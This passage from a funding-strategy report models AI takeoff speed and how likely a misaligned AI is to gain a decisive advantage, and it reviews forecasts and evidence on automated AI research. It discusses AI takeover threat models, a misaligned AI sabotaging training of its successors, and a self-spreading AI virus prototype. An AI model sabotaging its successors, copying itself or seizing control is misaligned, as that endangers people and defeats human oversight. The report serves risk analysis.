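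Safety research can contribute before takeoff, through the design of the original AI, and during takeoff, through corrections. Barrett and Baum do not know whether one of these would be enough or whether both must succeed, so they mark that junction of the tree with a question mark. To see why the answer matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that work before takeoff and corrections during a soft takeoff each fail half the time, independently. In a hard takeoff there is no chance to make corrections. The table gives the overall chance that the AI ends up with unsafe goals, and how much that chance falls if research lowers the failure rate of work before takeoff by one percentage point.

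| What safety requires | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind of work succeeds | 25%, falling by 0.5 points | 50%, falling by 1 point |
| Both kinds of work succeed | 75%, falling by 0.5 points | 100%, with no improvement |

If either is enough, early research is worth twice as much in a hard takeoff as in a soft one, because nothing else can work in a hard takeoff. If both are necessary, early research is worth nothing in a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff can therefore raise or lower the value of alignment research, depending on whether one is enough or both are necessary, a technical question that Barrett and Baum leave open.

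They do not rank any of the options, because they assign no probabilities to the tree. Many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree also leaves out rogue AI with limited power, since every path to catastrophe requires an AI to gain a decisive advantage. In the model, losing control to such an AI is not a catastrophe in itself, although a permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe as this report uses the term.

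Barrett and Baum also leave resilience out of the options they model, though they recognise that the rest of society could take measures to contain an AI. To compare resilience with alignment research, someone would have to add those measures, assign probabilities to the hard and soft branches, and estimate what each kind of spending achieves in each branch. Safety research alone has 30 separate links in the tree, each of which would need its own estimate.

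## How much weight each scenario deserves

No published forecast gives a funder the scenario weights. Most forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, and a date is weak evidence about takeoff speed. The few that cover speed don't cover whether a fast takeoff would give one AI lasting control of the world. They also include all futures, whereas the scenario weights apply only to futures in which a misaligned AI arises. A funder therefore has to build the weight of the fast band from three estimates: the chance of a fast takeoff, the chance that it produces a decisive strategic advantage, and how much more likely misalignment is when takeoff is fast.

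### From three estimates to one weight

Imagine 1,000 possible futures, with invented numbers. Takeoff is fast in 400 of them. Developers have less time to find faults in a fast takeoff, so suppose that a misaligned AI arises in 15% of the fast futures and 10% of the others. That makes 60 fast futures with a misaligned AI and 60 others. If 70% of those 60 fast takeoffs give the AI a decisive advantage, 42 of the 120 futures belong in the fast band, and its weight is 35%. In general,

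*weight of the fast band = d × (f × k) ÷ (f × k + 1 − f),*

where *f* is the chance of a fast takeoff, *k* is how many times likelier misalignment is in a fast takeoff, and *d* is the chance that a misaligned AI in a fast takeoff gains a decisive advantage. In the example, these are 40%, 1.5 and 70%.

Three funders with moderately different views get very different weights:

| Funder | Chance of a fast takeoff (*f*) | How many times likelier misalignment is (*k*) | Chance of decisive advantage (*d*) | Weight of the fast band |
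|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 1 | 60% | 18% |
| Ben | 40% | 1.5 | 70% | 35% |
| Chloe | 50% | 2 | 80% | 53% |

At the earlier example's break-even weight of 39%, Ana and Ben should fund resilience and Chloe should fund alignment research. Ben would switch to funding alignment research if he adopted any one of Chloe's three estimates, since each would raise his weight to at least 40%.

Ben must still divide the other 65% between the slow and limited bands. Fast takeoffs that stall count as limited and make up 15 points of this. The remaining 50 points are futures without a fast takeoff. If half of those are limited too, the limited band gets 40% and the slow band 25%. This favours resilience slightly more than an even split would and raises Ben's break-even weight to about 43%.

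### Forecasts of speed

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated how fast AI would improve if it fully automated AI research and all further progress came from better software. They guessed that, in that case, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

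The pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025 asked about growth in effective compute without making that assumption. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). These answers need not conflict with Davidson and Houlden's. If full automation had a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2029, a 60% chance of a threefold speed-up afterwards would mean a 20% chance overall.

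The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, measures takeoff as the time between milestones. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the first milestone is an automated coder, which fully automates coding, and the last is superintelligence. The superhuman AI researcher comes between them, at roughly the point where a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI.

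In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) predicted that this researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given only a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. The group's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). These forecasts concern arrival dates, so they raise the chance of a fast takeoff only for someone who also thinks that automated research would accelerate sharply.

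Paul Christiano's change of view is more telling, because he had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). By November he was predicting very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that prediction in *Quickly, There's No Time* but is more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default. Most people who fear AI takeover still expect extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

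These forecasters talk to one another and react to the same news. Several shortened their timelines after a single METR report, so a funder should not count those changes as independent evidence.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies now delegate much of their research to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Its coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in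 late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced.

Such figures measure how much work people have handed over to AI, not how much faster the research goes. If coding takes 40% of a project and AI does all of it instantly, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it goes only 1.7 times as fast. The remaining 60% might also be the hard part.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the pace of progress there. On 5 November 2026 they reported that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, judged by scores on well-specified tests. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario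 reached five months later.

This is the strongest published evidence for a fast takeoff, but its serious weakness is that outsiders cannot check the estimate. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying they were proprietary and could help competitors. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to say exactly how much. Performance on well-specified tests may also improve faster than the less clearly defined abilities that research or a takeover would need.

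#### When the loop would sustain itself

Research that runs at twice the old speed might stay at that speed. For a fast takeoff, each improvement in AI has to speed up the next one. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any more human researchers, computer chips or other outside inputs. Their test multiplies three quantities:

*return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.*

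Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has grown at about the same rate, so the researchers set the first quantity at 1. They estimate the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

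Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over that period, Anthropic's engineers went from little or no clear benefit from AI to a self-reported fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, and reaching 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated their gain. They conclude that the loop did not yet sustain itself, but that the gain per point was probably rising.

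The economists published their estimate before METR's November report, which does not overturn it. Anthropic's staff and computing power also grew, whereas the test is about what would happen if they stopped growing. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

#### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

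Chan and colleagues start from a later point, when AI does all the research. The pace of progress then depends on whether better AI adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find. They measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Historical data for three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

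With average values from those areas, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

*4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,*

by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today. A three-year programme to harden a power grid that began on the first day would be a little under half complete. Further doublings would take less than two weeks each and keep getting shorter, so the formula reaches infinite progress after about seven more weeks. That is impossible, as the researchers point out, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. But the shape of the curve matters to a funder. People might have more than a year of warning and then almost no time to use what they had learned.

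The result is sensitive to the estimates. If software quality fed back into research about half as strongly, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 31 months. For two of the three areas of research, the plausible range for *r* extends below 1, and progress would slow down if *r* were that low. The historical data also come from years when developers were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the apparent benefit of better software may have come from more chips. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise *r*.

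Several things could stop the loop even if *r* is above 1 at first. Research needs experiments, and if those experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the number of chips would limit progress. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on this mixed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. After the agent has made the easy improvements, the pace of progress depends again on whoever can make the harder ones.

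Each round of AI improving AI also takes time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this generation time is pivotal and that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Progress could still be faster than exponential without growing towards infinity. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so if every improvement needed a new training run, only four generations would fit in a year. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly.

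People could also slow takeoff deliberately. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown therefore overstate the chance of a fast takeoff, unless the forecaster thinks nobody will try to stop one.

The recent evidence makes a fast takeoff look more likely than it did to the survey's respondents in 2025. It does not show that one has begun, because a company can double its pace while its feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

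### How capable the systems are

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months after 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a doubling time of four to four and a half months. From a horizon of 16 hours, an AI needs about 3.4 doublings to handle tasks that take a person a working month. That would take about ten months if the horizon doubles every three months, and about fifteen if it doubles every four and a half.

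The best models have already reached the limit of what METR can measure. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The chart that many people watch for signs of a fast takeoff might therefore not show the start of one.

Even a correct reading of time horizons would be hard to turn into a forecast of automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

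Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark exaggerates what AI can do at work, because its tasks have answers that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. The internal data he cites from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. At OpenAI, the length of real task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This is evidence against an imminent fast takeoff, although Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

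People may disagree partly because they have different abilities in mind. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first in narrow areas where computers can check answers, such as software and mathematics. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Yet GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. An AI could be far ahead of humanity in mathematics and still be unable to run a factory or hold territory, which would place it in the limited band.

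The evidence for the limited band is more direct. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built from open-weight models. The virus breaks into computers and uses their graphics chips to run the AI that plans its next infections. The prototype shows that self-copying AI does not require a leading company's model, but not that such a virus could survive once defenders were hunting it across real networks. Its need for suitable chips also gives defenders something to look for.

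The Hugging Face attack also involved AI systems that people could stop. Such incidents in 2026 show that the limited band is possible, but a funder can't set its weight by counting them, because a much stronger AI may arise later in the same future. The funder should classify each future by the most dangerous misaligned AI that arises in it. Otherwise a future could count in two bands, and the weights would add up to more than 100%.

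### Whether one AI could pull far ahead

Even a very fast takeoff might leave several AIs at about the same level. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the gap stayed that small while progress was gradual, a misaligned leader would face opponents with nearly equal tools, which supports giving more weight to the slow and limited bands.

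Like the six-month lead in weapons, a four-month gap matters much more when progress is faster. At today's rate, software quality grows by a factor of about 1.9 in four months. In the calculation that reached a tenfold pace after 17 months, it grows by a factor of roughly 24 in the last four months. A follower that stayed exactly four months behind on the same path would therefore go from about half as efficient as the leader to about a twenty-fourth as efficient. More chips could make up for some of that, but the follower might also fall further behind because it may not have enough chips to follow the same path.

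The published gap could also be misleading because it compares publicly available models, while companies use new systems internally first. A developer that kept its best research system secret might have a much larger lead than outsiders could measure, though rivals might steal the system or copy its methods.

The source of the acceleration also affects how widely power is spread. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, because the feedback happens inside a few data centres. An explosion that also needed AI to improve chip design and build more chip factories would spread power more widely, because it would involve many countries and industries. The fastest kind of takeoff is therefore also the most likely to leave one actor far ahead, so a funder should estimate *d* separately for each kind of takeoff.

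Whether even a large lead would be decisive is mostly a matter of judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, told readers in November that AI systems emerging from the feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Chan and colleagues think that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But they also say this might not happen, because superhuman AI may not speed up technology much if it has to wait for experiments and build new supply chains, and because AI can speed up repairs in cyberspace as well as attacks. Defence against disease is harder to accelerate, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

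No current test measures *d*. Time horizons and mathematical proofs show what an AI can do alone, but not whether anyone could stop it. A better estimate would need evidence about how well attackers with a known lead do against defenders who also use AI.

### Whether a fast takeoff makes misalignment likelier

Cunningham and colleagues note that a shorter takeoff leaves developers less time to put safeguards in place. Automating AI research could make this worse, because people who no longer do the research may lose the skills to notice when something is wrong with it, and a misaligned AI could sabotage the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues also report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the risk of people losing control of AI might increase if AI fully builds its own successors.

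AI could also speed up safety research. If it sped up safety research as much as everything else, a fast takeoff might not make misalignment more likely, and *k* would be close to 1. Nobody has measured *k*, but a value between 1 and 2 seems reasonable, because most of the specific mechanisms would increase the risk of misalignment while safety research would continue to advance. If misalignment is already very likely in a slow takeoff, *k* cannot be much above 1. For example, if the probability of misalignment in a slow takeoff is 80%, *k* can be at most 1.25, even if misalignment is certain in a fast takeoff.

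### A defensible range

A reasonable range for the chance of a fast takeoff is 20% to 60%. The low end matches the median expert's estimate in the 2025 survey, and the high end matches Davidson and Houlden's estimate for a threefold compression if full automation were certain. The range for decisive advantage, 40% to 80%, rests on weaker evidence. It reflects how quickly a small lead could grow and how little anyone knows about whether opponents could still resist. With middle values of 40%, 1.5 and 60%, the fast band gets a weight of 30%.

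| Estimate that changes | Range | Weight of the fast band |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 20% to 60% | 16% to 42% |
| Chance of decisive advantage | 40% to 80% | 20% to 40% |
| How many times likelier misalignment is | 1 to 2 | 24% to 34% |
| All three together | As above | 8% to 60% |

The evidence is therefore compatible with weights above or below the example's 39% break-even point. The chance of a fast takeoff has the widest range of estimates, and it is also the estimate AI companies could do most to improve. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published data in November 2026 on how well successive models predict text during their initial training, and asked other companies to do the same. Such data would help show whether the pace of progress is changing. To tell whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, researchers also need to know how companies divide their research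 spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much goes to running AI systems.
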